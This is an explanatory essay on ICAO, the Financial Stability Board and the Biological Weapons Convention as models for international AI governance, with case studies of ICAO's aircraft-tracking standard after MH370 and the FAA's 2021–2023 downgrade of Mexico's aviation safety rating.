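# ICAO, the Financial Stability Board and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for international AI governance

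## Three bodies and three kinds of coordination problem

International AI governance is the attempt by states, often with the participation of companies and scientists, to agree on common rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it relies on comparisons with older arrangements. Three of these are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes safety standards for air travel; the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the financial authorities of large economies coordinate their rules; and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons.

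ICAO, the Financial Stability Board and the Biological Weapons Convention deal with different kinds of coordination problem. An aircraft takes off under one country's rules and lands under another's, so governments need the rules to match, and nearly all of them gain when they do. Interests conflict more in banking, because a country that regulates its banks loosely may attract business while the losses from a failed bank spread abroad. Each regulator therefore wants some assurance that the others will be strict too. Biological weapons pose a problem of secrecy. Every government might prefer a world without them and still fear that a rival keeps a hidden programme, and much of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses.

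### ICAO: a treaty with an organization attached

Delegates from 54 of the 55 invited states met in Chicago on 1 November 1944, many of them from countries still under occupation. By 7 December, according to ICAO's history of the conference, 52 states had signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention. It needed 26 ratifications to take effect, and the last came in March 1947. A provisional organization operated until ICAO came into being on 4 April 1947. ICAO became a specialized agency of the United Nations that October.

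ICAO's 193 member states meet every three years in an Assembly, which elects a Council of 36 states to govern between meetings. The Council adopts ICAO's Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) on the advice of technical panels. A state must follow the standards unless it notifies ICAO of a "difference" between a standard and its own rules; recommended practices are advisory. ICAO also audits its members. According to David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz's aviation chapter in *Global Governance* (2024), Microsoft's collection of case studies of international institutions, the auditors examine governments' laws and regulations and leave airlines and airports to the national authorities.

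ICAO does not regulate anyone directly. It describes interpreting and implementing its standards as a sovereign responsibility of states, and only national authorities can ground an unsafe type of aircraft. The penalties in the Chicago Convention, which ICAO sets out in its answers to common questions, are part of the procedure for settling disputes between states. Members may suspend the voting power of a state in default (Article 88), and they must keep an airline out of their airspace if the Council has decided that the airline is defying a final ruling (Article 87). Heffernan and Schwartz add that states rarely bring such disputes to ICAO and that the Council decides them even more rarely. The penalty airlines have reason to fear is the loss of market access, the permission to operate in another country, which individual governments control.

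### The FSB: a network of regulators

The FSB came out of the financial crisis of 2008. Leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, created it at their London summit in April 2009 to succeed the Financial Stability Forum, which dated from 1999 and the aftermath of the Asian financial crisis. The G20 endorsed the new body's charter at Pittsburgh that September. (Christina Parajon Skinner, in her chapter on financial institutions for Microsoft, places the founding at the Cannes summit. By the FSB's own account the Cannes summit, in November 2011, called for putting the existing board on a more lasting organizational basis.)

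Most members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors from the G20 countries, Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. International bodies such as the European Central Bank are also members. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, houses the FSB and provides its secretariat.

The FSB is not based on a treaty. It acknowledges that its decisions do not legally bind its members and that it works by "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members nevertheless commit to implementing agreed standards at home and submit to peer review, in which other members examine their rules and practice. A standing committee runs the reviews and, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, reports on members' progress to the Plenary, which includes all members. The Washington think tank Brookings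 (2016) observed that as long as the FSB remains this kind of network, its members must bear much of the responsibility for carrying out its decisions.

An American official who agrees to a standard at the FSB must still take it through domestic rulemaking, with public notice and comment, before any American bank has to follow it. The design has merit because the people who agree on a policy often have the authority to apply it at home. Skinner worries about the legitimacy of these networks because unelected regulators set them up among themselves without authorization from any national legislature.

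### The BWC: a prohibition without a police force

Unlike ICAO and the FSB, the Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty, not an organization. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its more than 180 member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological or toxin weapons. They gather at review conferences, normally every five years, and at smaller meetings in between. A handful of officials in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, organize the meetings and collect the information that members share each year about laboratories, outbreaks and related matters as confidence-building measures.

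The unit cannot inspect a laboratory, rule on whether a state has cheated or write a new obligation. A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A weapons ban can provide for inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does through an organization with its own inspectors. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes negotiations over verification as fraught for the chemical treaty and unsuccessful for the biological one.

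### Binding law, soft law and what happens after a breach

ICAO and the BWC rest on treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The FSB produces soft law, meaning agreed international rules that are not legally binding and take effect through national law, reputation or markets. Julia Morse, the political scientist who wrote the theory chapter for Microsoft's collection, describes a drift from treaties to soft law. The number of treaty-based organizations grew from 66 in 1945 to 313 by the end of the Cold War. Since then, governments have turned more to informal bodies. There are now nearly 150 of these, more than twice as many as at the end of the Cold War.

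Her explanation is that treaties offer stability but take years to negotiate, and that governments accept closer monitoring and more frequent revision when a standard lacks the force of international law. Her example is bank capital rules. The Basel Committee, an informal group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued a new accord, Basel III, within about three years of the 2008 crisis, which is quick for an international agreement. But Skinner, writing for the same 2024 publication, found that the United States was still in the last phases of implementing it, so informality sped up the agreement much more than its adoption into law.

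Legal form also does not determine whether a rule has any effect. As Morse points out, the Security Council can authorize the use of force but rarely does. By contrast, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an informal body that sets rules against money laundering, has spread its recommendations across some 200 economies. The word "governance" often covers three jobs that are useful to separate: setting a rule, checking whether anyone follows it, and punishing those who do not.

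| | Sets the rule | Checks compliance | Punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | The Council adopts standards | ICAO audits states; some governments run their own checks | Individual governments, by restricting market access |
| FSB | Members agree on policies | Members review one another | Nobody formally; members rely on publicity and peer pressure |
| BWC | The treaty text contains the ban | No inspectorate | The Security Council, if a member complains and no permanent member vetoes action |

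ICAO does not certify countries. It publishes audit findings, and governments decide for themselves whose flights to admit, sometimes using their own separate assessments. People misdescribe this row of the table most often. Ho and colleagues, for instance, write of states barring flights from jurisdictions "without ICAO-certification". An AI body with auditors would reproduce only the checking unless a large market was also willing to shut countries out.

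### What states get from an institution

The political scientist Robert Keohane offered a standard explanation for why governments take part in bodies that can compel so little. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that institutions reduce gaps in information, establish something like legal liability and lower transaction costs. Morse describes these three purposes more plainly as improving information, making the consequences of rule-breaking more severe, and making cooperation easier.

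ICAO provides information through its published audits, which are useful to an aviation authority that cannot easily send its own inspectors to 192 other countries. The clearest example of consequences comes from FATF, which since 2010 has kept public "black" and "grey" lists of countries that fall short of its standards. The lists are officially not coercive, but banks elsewhere typically respond by charging customers from listed countries more and delaying their transactions. Morse judges this pressure extremely effective. Smoother cooperation is perhaps the easiest of the three to undervalue. Financial regulators who meet regularly at the FSB already know one another when a bank gets into trouble.

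The BWC scores poorly on this scale. Its information exchange relies on what states choose to report about themselves, and any consequences depend on the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can veto action against themselves and their allies.

Morse also explains when each kind of pressure tends to fail. Reputational pressure works while states share priorities, but may fall short once their interests diverge. Punishment by outside governments or markets depends on their having their own reasons to punish. Even a strong legal regime is unlikely to override a core security concern. Efforts to govern AI could easily face all three limits at once, because governments see AI as a source of commercial and military advantage as well as a hazard.

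### How the comparisons reached AI

Institutional analogies became common in AI policy in 2023. The paper by Ho and colleagues appeared that July, with eleven authors from universities and the AI developers Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They proposed four possible institutions: a scientific panel to build consensus on risks, a standards body, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. The standards body is the proposal that draws on aviation. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They cited as precedents ICAO, FATF and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

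Microsoft gathered experts at its Redmond campus in October 2023 and then invited each to write a chapter for a collection. The collection added the FSB to the cases under study, alongside ICAO, the IAEA and bodies for climate science and particle physics. It has no chapter on the BWC.

Microsoft, which develops and sells AI, commissioned these chapters, so some caution is in order, mostly about its choice of cases and its policy recommendations. One of the three outcomes it wants from international governance is "regulatory interoperability", meaning national rules that fit together, which would lower compliance costs for any company that sells AI in many countries. But the invited authors do not read like advocates for their institutions. Heffernan and Schwartz complain of bureaucracy and politics at ICAO, and Skinner calls the record of the financial bodies mixed. Microsoft concluded that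 it is more useful to ask which functions AI governance needs than which institution it should imitate.

That is sensible, but a function that works in one field may depend on something the other field lacks. Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons raise this objection. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, that much of it is digital and hard to detect, that private firms lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can still be useful despite such differences. It is worth knowing that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

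Whether AI governance can borrow a feature from another institution depends on what made the feature work there and whether the same condition holds for AI. According to Morse, states admitted IAEA inspectors because they gained access to nuclear technology they could not otherwise get, and because American and Soviet interests happened to align on the matter. Anyone who proposes inspectors for AI therefore has to say what the inspected states would receive in return, and why Washington and Beijing would both want them to accept.

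When a precedent failed, the test is whether the cause of its failure also applies to AI. If biological inspection is hard partly because a weapons laboratory can resemble a vaccine laboratory, the question is whether dangerous AI work is any easier to tell from harmless work. Ho and colleagues saw some hope of at least locating the work, because training an advanced model takes a great deal of compute (the hardware and calculations behind it) and large data centres are difficult to hide. But they also cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

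## How ICAO makes a safety standard: aircraft tracking after flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Its transponder, the device that replies to air traffic control radar, had stopped working. Radar covers little of the open ocean in any case, and international rules did not yet require airlines to track their own aircraft there.

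ICAO responded with a few paragraphs in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the annex on operating aircraft. They are a tiny part of ICAO's rulebook, which has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs) across 19 annexes and six sets of procedures. But their history is well documented, so we can trace them from the accident to national law.

ICAO's *Aircraft Tracking Implementation Guidelines* (2017) reproduce the tracking provisions. Under the main standard, an airline "shall" track its larger aeroplanes over the ocean by automated reports at least every 15 minutes, unless air traffic controllers already receive the position that often. The standard covers aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 45,500 kilograms and more than 19 seats. A recommended practice, which uses "should", extends the same interval to all airspace and to aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms. The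 verb matters because a state must report a difference from a standard, while ICAO only encourages it to report a difference from a recommended practice.

Airlines may choose their own equipment, including the satellite link of a passenger entertainment system if they adapt it to transmit positions. Pilots' voice reports generally do not count, because making one every 15 minutes would add too much to the crew's work. If tracking fails after take-off, the flight may continue. An airliner cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in the 15 minutes between reports, so the rule can narrow the search for a wreck without giving its exact location.

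### Drafting and consultation

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits members to seek the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules and requires ICAO to adopt standards for that purpose. Article 54(l) assigns this task to the Council, which is to designate the standards as Annexes to the Convention. Specialists work on a text before it reaches the Council. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the panels and working groups generally consist of experts from governments and industry, and accident investigations are one source of proposals.

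A draft then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which has nineteen members according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. The Commission reviews the draft, sends it to states and international organizations for comment, revises it and makes a recommendation to the Council. The Council relies on the Commission to handle 17 of the 19 annexes, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers.

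ICAO hurried the tracking rules through these steps. A special meeting in Montreal on 12 and 13 May 2014 agreed on a near-term strategy for tracking all airline flights. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, coordinated a task force that reported to ICAO in December. The Air Navigation Commission considered a draft on 29 January 2015. Five days later, ICAO announced that member states at a safety conference with more than 850 participants had recommended a standard for tracking flights every 15 minutes and a faster process for adopting it.

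ICAO's *Search and Rescue* (2015), a paper for a regional meeting in Bahrain, describes the consultation that followed. ICAO wrote to its members on 25 February and gave them until 15 May to comment. When the heads of Middle Eastern aviation authorities met in Doha that April, several states raised concerns about the cost of equipment, training and new regulations. Sudan, which was under an embargo, was worried about whether it could install and maintain the equipment at all. Participants suggested alternatives for airlines that could not equip their aircraft, such as compulsory position reports.

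The final rules did not accept manual reporting as a general substitute for automated reporting. But in February 2017, the Council added a standard that lets an airline's home state approve gaps in automated reporting if the airline shows how it will manage the risk. ICAO had in mind polar routes, equipment that breaks before departure and short flights with brief gaps in coverage.

On 19 February 2015, a few days before the consultation opened, ICAO had also set up a group to try out tracking with equipment already in use. AIN's *ICAO Work Group Recommends Tracking Deadline Extension* (2015) described this group as having substantial airline participation. In September 2015 the group proposed moving the application date from November 2016 to November 2018, because airlines might find the technology complicated to use. ICAO took the later date. Aviation Week's *Hold steady on tracking deadline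 warns IATA as technology develops* says that ICAO adopted a 2016 target and then pushed it back after IATA and others questioned it. AIN's report predates the Council's vote by nearly two months, so the date probably changed while the standard was still being drafted.

### The vote and the right to object

Article 90 of the Convention requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, 24 of its 36 members, to adopt a standard. The Council then submits the text to every member state. The text becomes effective after three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states (97 of 193) "register their disapproval" before then.

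Article 90 does not require the Assembly to approve each standard, although some secondary accounts include this step. According to ICAO, the Council may refer a matter to the Assembly if it wishes. Doing so routinely would be slow, because the Assembly meets only once every three years, while a standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

ICAO treats a government's silence as consent. Its *Adoption of Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I* (2022), a letter to member states about a later tracking rule, asks for replies only from governments that disapprove and treats the rest as having no objection. Ordinary treaty amendments usually bind a state only after it takes some action, whereas a state must act to avoid being bound by an ICAO amendment. *ICAO Amendment Process*, from the aviation website Bolt Flight, claims that a majority has never rejected an amendment. That is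 plausible, given how much coordination 97 objections would need, but ICAO's own records would be better evidence.

States agreed to ICAO's procedure once, when they ratified the Chicago Convention, and it has applied to them since. Before a new AI body could treat its members' silence as agreement to a binding rule, they would have to ratify a treaty that allowed it.

The Council adopted the tracking rules on 10 November 2015, and they became effective on 20 March 2016. "Effective" here means that the text is final and governments should start preparing. Airlines did not yet have to do anything. ICAO expected states to have put the rules in place by the applicability date, 8 November 2018, and its auditors could ask about them from then on.

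### National law and the filing of differences

ICAO standards apply to airlines through national law. In Sri Lanka, for instance, the director general of civil aviation issued the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Tracking Implementation Guidelines* as a directive under a domestic statute on 28 August 2018, ten weeks before the standard's applicability date. Implementing a rule takes more work than publishing it. ICAO reminds governments that compliance also requires staff, equipment and effective enforcement, and its task list for the 2022 amendment includes retraining inspectors and revising their checklists.

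Under Article 38, a state that "finds it impracticable to comply in all respects" with a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must file a difference by giving ICAO "immediate notification". In practice, ICAO asks for the notice at least a month before the applicability date, on a form or through a restricted website. The state identifies the paragraph, describes how its own rule differs, explains why and gives any date by which it plans to comply. ICAO makes the notice available to the other members.

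Many differences do not reflect lax regulation. ICAO puts a difference in Category A if the national rule is stricter than the standard, Category B if the state uses another method or a rule of a different character, and Category C if the national rule is weaker, incomplete or missing. Objecting to a standard does not count as filing a difference, so a government that registered its disapproval under Article 90 but failed to block the standard must still file a difference under Article 38 if it does not intend to comply.

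ICAO describes its standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. A government that reports honestly can therefore opt out easily. If a government ignores the letter altogether, the standard formally binds it in full, but a foreign airline flying there cannot tell from ICAO's records that local practice is different.

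In its 2022 letter, ICAO recalls that the Assembly and the Council have repeatedly found the timeliness and currency of notifications "not entirely satisfactory". The letter gives no count of the states that file late or never. If nobody publishes that number, outsiders cannot tell how uniformly states follow the annexes in practice.

An IATA spokesman told Aviation Today in 2020 (*Keeping Track of GADSS*) that a recent survey had found that many states had enacted the 15-minute tracking rules, but none had yet enacted the follow-up rules for aircraft in distress. Those rules did not yet apply, so this was not a breach, but it is partial evidence that governments legislate late.

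The European Union, by contrast, routinely files differences. The Council of the European Union (2020), made up of ministers from EU governments, recorded a unanimous vote to notify ICAO of a difference that concerned only the application dates of four amendments. The same year, the European Commission (2020) drew up a further set of differences, including some from Annex 6. Ranking countries by how many differences they have filed would therefore be a mistake, because a long list may only mean that a country has enough legal staff to keep its filings up to date.

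### How long it took

The dates below come from ICAO's guidelines and its 2015 regional paper, apart from that of the disappearance itself.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| MH370 disappears | 8 March 2014 | |
| Special meeting agrees on a tracking strategy | 12–13 May 2014 | 2 months |
| Air Navigation Commission considers a draft | 29 January 2015 | 8½ months |
| ICAO sends the draft to states | 25 February 2015 | 4 weeks |
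| Comments close | 15 May 2015 | 11 weeks |
| Council adopts the rules | 10 November 2015 | 6 months |
| Rules become effective | 20 March 2016 | 4 months |
| Rules become applicable | 8 November 2018 | 2 years 7½ months |

ICAO adopted a standard 20 months after the accident and nine and a half months after the Commission first considered the draft, which is fast for a body with more than 190 members. But the standard did not become applicable until four years and eight months after the accident, and nearly two-thirds of that time came after the vote. The gap between adoption and applicability is normally about eight months. For example, ICAO adopted related changes for air traffic services in March 2024 and made them applicable that November (ICAO, 2024). The gap for the tracking rules was three years, to give airlines time to prepare.

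How much the three years achieved is debatable. Aviation Today (2018) reported that by the time the rules applied, most major airlines could already meet them. The deadline mostly affected the airlines that were behind.

A second rule from the same programme took far longer. It requires new aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms to transmit their position automatically at least once a minute when in distress. The 2015 draft called for a system that would keep transmitting after the aircraft lost electrical power, with the aim of locating an accident site to within six nautical miles (about 11 kilometres). Airlines could not comply by adapting their existing equipment, so manufacturers had to design new equipment and regulators had to certify it on each type of aircraft.

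On 8 March 2016, ICAO announced that it had adopted this distress-tracking rule (ICAO 2016). (The 2022 letter gives the adoption date as 10 May 2016, which must be an error if the announcement is right.) The rule was to cover aircraft that entered service from 1 January 2021. In March 2020 the Council moved the date to 2023. ICAO's press office told Aviation Week (*ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*) that industry was not ready and that countries could not realistically have enforced the original deadline. In July 2022 the Council postponed the rule again, so that it covered aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate from 1 January 2024, and gave owners until 1 January 2025, almost eleven years after MH370 disappeared, to install the system.

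The pandemic explains part of the second delay, because it disrupted supply chains and left aircraft undelivered, but it does not explain the first. ICAO attributed the first delay partly to governments, which had not written certification requirements detailed enough for manufacturers to work from. The Council agreed on a goal within two years of the accident, but engineers also needed to know which tests the equipment must pass. AI standards could easily have the same problem, since it is much easier to agree that a model should be safe than to specify a test for it.

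ICAO told its members that some manufacturers would miss even the 2025 date because certification was still running late, and that some states were granting national exemptions. The Dominican Republic's *Technical Limitations for the Implementation of the Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System*, a paper for ICAO's 42nd Assembly, then raised the difficulties that developing countries face in applying the rule.

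ICAO can amend a standard quickly when it wants to. It used its "urgent action" procedure for the 2022 amendment, which postponed a safety requirement, and the Council voted about seven months after the industry's warning.

### Who supplies the expertise

Industry shaped the tracking rules at almost every stage. The 15-minute interval came from a report by IATA's task force, according to Wings Magazine's *Delegates suggest new 15-minute real-time tracking as standard* (2015). IATA (2015) welcomed the decision to set a performance target and let airlines choose how to meet it. IATA later called its own role in building the wider tracking system "instrumental" (*ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT) Implementation*).

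Involving industry is useful because airlines know what equipment their fleets carry and how much extra work a crew can take on over the Pacific at night. A rule written by officials alone might have required hardware that nobody could deliver, and the distress-tracking rule came close to doing so even with industry's help.

The objection is that the companies that must pay for a rule also help decide how demanding it is and when it starts. AIN's *Airlines Mixed on IATA Flight Tracking Recommendations* (2014) reported that several airlines refused to endorse the task force's report in full. Tony Tyler, then head of IATA, told Runway Girl Network that they could not endorse what would be "practically unachievable for some". A limit that the least prepared airlines can accept is likely to be modest. A group with many airline members then requested and received two more years.

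The 2022 postponement is a clearer case, because the evidence for it came largely from the companies that would benefit from it. ICAO lists its own secretariat as the source, "based on information provided by industry". IATA and the manufacturers' association reported that up to 1,050 aircraft built without the equipment faced late delivery. ICAO used their information to estimate that keeping the existing deadline would cost $175 million to $262 million.

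The upper figure in that estimate matches 1,050 aircraft at $250,000 each, the letter's figure for leasing costs. It therefore seems to leave out the revenue lost while an aircraft is in the workshop, which the letter puts at $830,000 to $2.4 million per aircraft. So the total may be too low by the industry's own numbers. Nothing in the letter indicates that anyone outside the industry had checked those numbers.

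The two associations had proposed a two-year extension, while search and rescue organizations wanted as many aircraft to carry the equipment as under the old deadline. ICAO compromised by moving the cutoff for which aircraft the rule covers by one year and allowing a further year to install the system. Its impact assessment rated the change's short-term effect on safety as negative.

Governments outside the drafting groups find it harder to influence a standard. The Council of the European Union has complained that ICAO sometimes issues documents only ten working days before the meeting that votes on them, so the EU has to settle its position while the text is still under discussion. If the EU finds this difficult, an aviation authority with a handful of staff will probably have little say in the final wording.

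## ICAO audits and the loss of market access: Mexico, 2021 to 2023

A government that has little say in the wording of an ICAO standard still has a strong commercial reason to meet it. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, each member must recognize the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue, if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. When a Mexican airliner lands in Houston, American officials accept its certificate and its pilots' licences instead of testing the aircraft and crew again. Without mutual recognition, an airline would need separate approval from every country it served.

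If a country's requirements fall below the minimum, other members no longer have to accept its certificates. Read literally, Article 33 covers only a country's written requirements. But a government can copy ICAO's rules into its law and then hire too few inspectors to apply them, and foreign officials cannot detect that shortage by reading the law.

### What the auditors examine

ICAO began assessing states' safety oversight in 1997, through voluntary, confidential assessments. In 1999 it launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which is meant to cover every member. By January 2025, ICAO had examined 187 of its 193 member states. Those 187 states oversee 99% of international air traffic.

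The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. Five are things a government sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an aviation authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are tasks the authority then carries out: licensing people and companies, continuing to check them, and making sure that safety problems get fixed.

Auditors work from a standard list of "protocol questions". ICAO's *USOAP Continuous Monitoring Approach (CMA) Workshop* (2023) counts 790 questions in the 2020 edition, from 186 on airworthiness to 13 on the organization of the aviation authority. If government officials cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditor marks it "not satisfactory" and issues a finding, which stays open until ICAO verifies a correction.

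ICAO turns the answers into an "effective implementation" score:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, perhaps because it does not design or build aircraft. If auditors find 490 of the remaining 700 satisfactory, the country scores 490 ÷ 700, or 70%. If it then corrects 35 of its failings and ICAO verifies the corrections, its score rises to 525 ÷ 700, or 75%.

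Every question has the same weight, which is a weakness. The 2020 edition has 113 questions on surveillance and 52 on resolving safety problems. A country to which all 790 questions applied could fail all 165 of these and still score 79%. No real country is likely to do this, but ICAO now also calculates a separate score for the last three elements and another for the 212 priority questions that bear most directly on safety risks.

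Experts who reviewed the programme for ICAO also found that some questions were unrelated to safety oversight and distorted the score. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* records their objection to questions based on recommended practices or guidance instead of binding standards. The 2017 edition had 943 questions, and the 2020 edition had far fewer. Switching to the 2020 edition lowered the global average by 1.53% even though no country had changed its practice, so small changes in the score over time mean little.

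### Significant safety concerns

ICAO reserves its most serious warning, a "significant safety concern", for cases of immediate risk. It applies if a government lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO can raise a concern during an audit or at any other time, based on information it receives.

An ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss a preliminary concern. If it confirms the concern, it notifies the government, which has another 15 days to respond with evidence. If the committee finds the response insufficient, ICAO posts the concern on a restricted website that member states can read. If the government has still not resolved the problem after 90 days, ICAO makes the concern public.

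In the public notice, ICAO uses standard wording to state that the country is not providing sufficient oversight, and that this does not necessarily mean its airlines are unsafe. The audits matter even though ICAO cannot punish anyone, because it sends the technical details to all member states so that they can take any action they consider necessary.

ICAO issued a significant safety concern against Thailand, for example, after a January 2015 audit in which the country met only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines that year, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December.

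The warning can also last for years. In December 2012, ICAO identified a concern about how Haiti certified its airlines, and ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019) announced in October 2019 that it was resolved. In April 2025, three African states had five open concerns between them, all about flight procedures and the inspection of navigation aids, according to ICAO's *Significant Safety Concerns in the Region* (2025). Publicity will not do much for a country that cannot afford the specialists it needs. The same paper proposed technical assistance and shared inspection costs.

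Russia disputes that ICAO uses the warning impartially. In June 2022, ICAO posted a concern about aircraft that appeared on both the Russian register and a foreign one. ICAO (2022) reminded its members that, under Articles 31 and 32 of the Convention, only the state in which an aircraft is lawfully registered can validly issue its airworthiness certificate and crew licences. Double registration therefore undermines the certificates that other countries would have to recognize.

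The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper for ICAO's Assembly, called the decision political. Russia objected that ICAO had sent no auditors and that the public flag covered airworthiness in general, although thousands of Russia's aircraft had only one registration. It also pointed to its score of 80.69% in its last full audit. The complaint about the flag's breadth is reasonable. The score is a poor defence, because it dates from 2014–2015 and a country with a high average can still have one dangerous failing. ICAO also did not need to visit Russia to establish that two countries had registered the same aircraft.

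### What Mexico lost and what it kept

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, itself assesses the aviation authority of every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell tickets jointly with American airlines. It judges these authorities against ICAO's minimum standards, not American regulations. It puts countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2. In Mexico's case, the United States therefore both checked compliance with ICAO's standards and imposed the penalty.

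The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded the country to Category 2 on 25 May. *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) reported "several areas of non-compliance" without listing them. The FAA defines a Category 2 country as one that lacks the laws needed to oversee its airlines, or whose aviation authority falls short in an area such as expertise, trained staff, record keeping or inspections. The downgrade was Mexico's second, after one in 2010, according to Simple Flying's *The FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Air Safety Rating* (2021).

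Mexican airlines could continue their existing services to the United States, under closer FAA scrutiny, but could not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own flight numbers, a practice called code-sharing. Delta had to remove its code from Aeromexico's flights, but Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). NBAA, the American business aviation association, expected many Mexican charter operators to lose access to the United States altogether.

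The freeze was more expensive for Mexican airlines because it came as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexico had been the most common foreign destination for American air travellers the month before the downgrade, according to Reuters' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico and compete for passengers that Mexican airlines could not add flights to carry.

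Mexico took almost 28 months to recover its rating, although its deputy transport minister, Carlos Moran, had told Reuters that he expected "a relatively quick and easy process". The FAA signed technical assistance agreements with the Mexican authority and sent a team of safety experts several times. It returned Mexico to Category 1 on 14 September 2023 (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). Mexican airlines could then add routes again, and American airlines could put their codes back on Mexican flights. Recovery was also slow for Costa Rica, which entered Category 2 in May 2019 and was still there in January 2021, when its officials met the FAA for a final review (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Upgrades Costa Rica’s Safety Assessment Rating*).

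The FAA deliberately kept the penalty moderate. It penalized Mexico for weak oversight by limiting its airlines' growth, which put pressure on the government without stranding passengers. Mexican airlines kept flying to American cities, which the FAA would be very unlikely to have allowed if it had thought their planes were about to crash. Mexico received the FAA's help while it was under this pressure, so the case cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

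### The European list of banned airlines

The FAA rates countries, whereas the European Commission, under Regulation 2111/2005, keeps a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU or may do so only under restrictions. The Commission often lists every airline from a country whose aviation authority it does not trust, which makes its list more like a country rating.

But the European system lets the Commission readmit a well-run airline before it lifts the ban on the country's other airlines. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted the national carrier Garuda in 2009 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Aeromexico could not get out of Category 2 through its own safety record, however good, because the FAA's rating applied to Mexico as a whole. A full European ban is harsher than Category 2 while it lasts, though, because it stops existing flights as well as new ones.

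### Whether the audits have made flying safer

Safety oversight has improved slowly. The average score across 159 states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. In July 2026, ICAO put the global average for 2025 at 69%.

| ICAO region | Aviation law, 2024 | Surveillance, 2024 | Resolving safety problems, 2014 | Resolving safety problems, 2024 |
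|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85% | 77% | 69% | 70% |
| South America | 78% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| Middle East | 84% | 68% | 54% | 61% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69% | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 75% | 58% | 64% | 57% |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 74% | 46% | 24% | 38% |
| Western and central Africa | 83% | 48% | 29% | 36% |

States in western and central Africa score nearly as well on aviation law as those in Europe, but only about half as well on resolving safety problems. A government can adopt a model law once, but it has to pay and retain inspectors every year. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences from ICAO standards, and other countries cannot rely on filings from the rest.

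ICAO also compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39 (44%), by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall average gain of 4.9 points as a sign that its audits help, which is a generous reading given how many scores fell.

Flying has become safer. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA figures in ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. Single-year figures are much less informative. The accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and fell to 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the 2025 deaths to the crash of an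 Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad.

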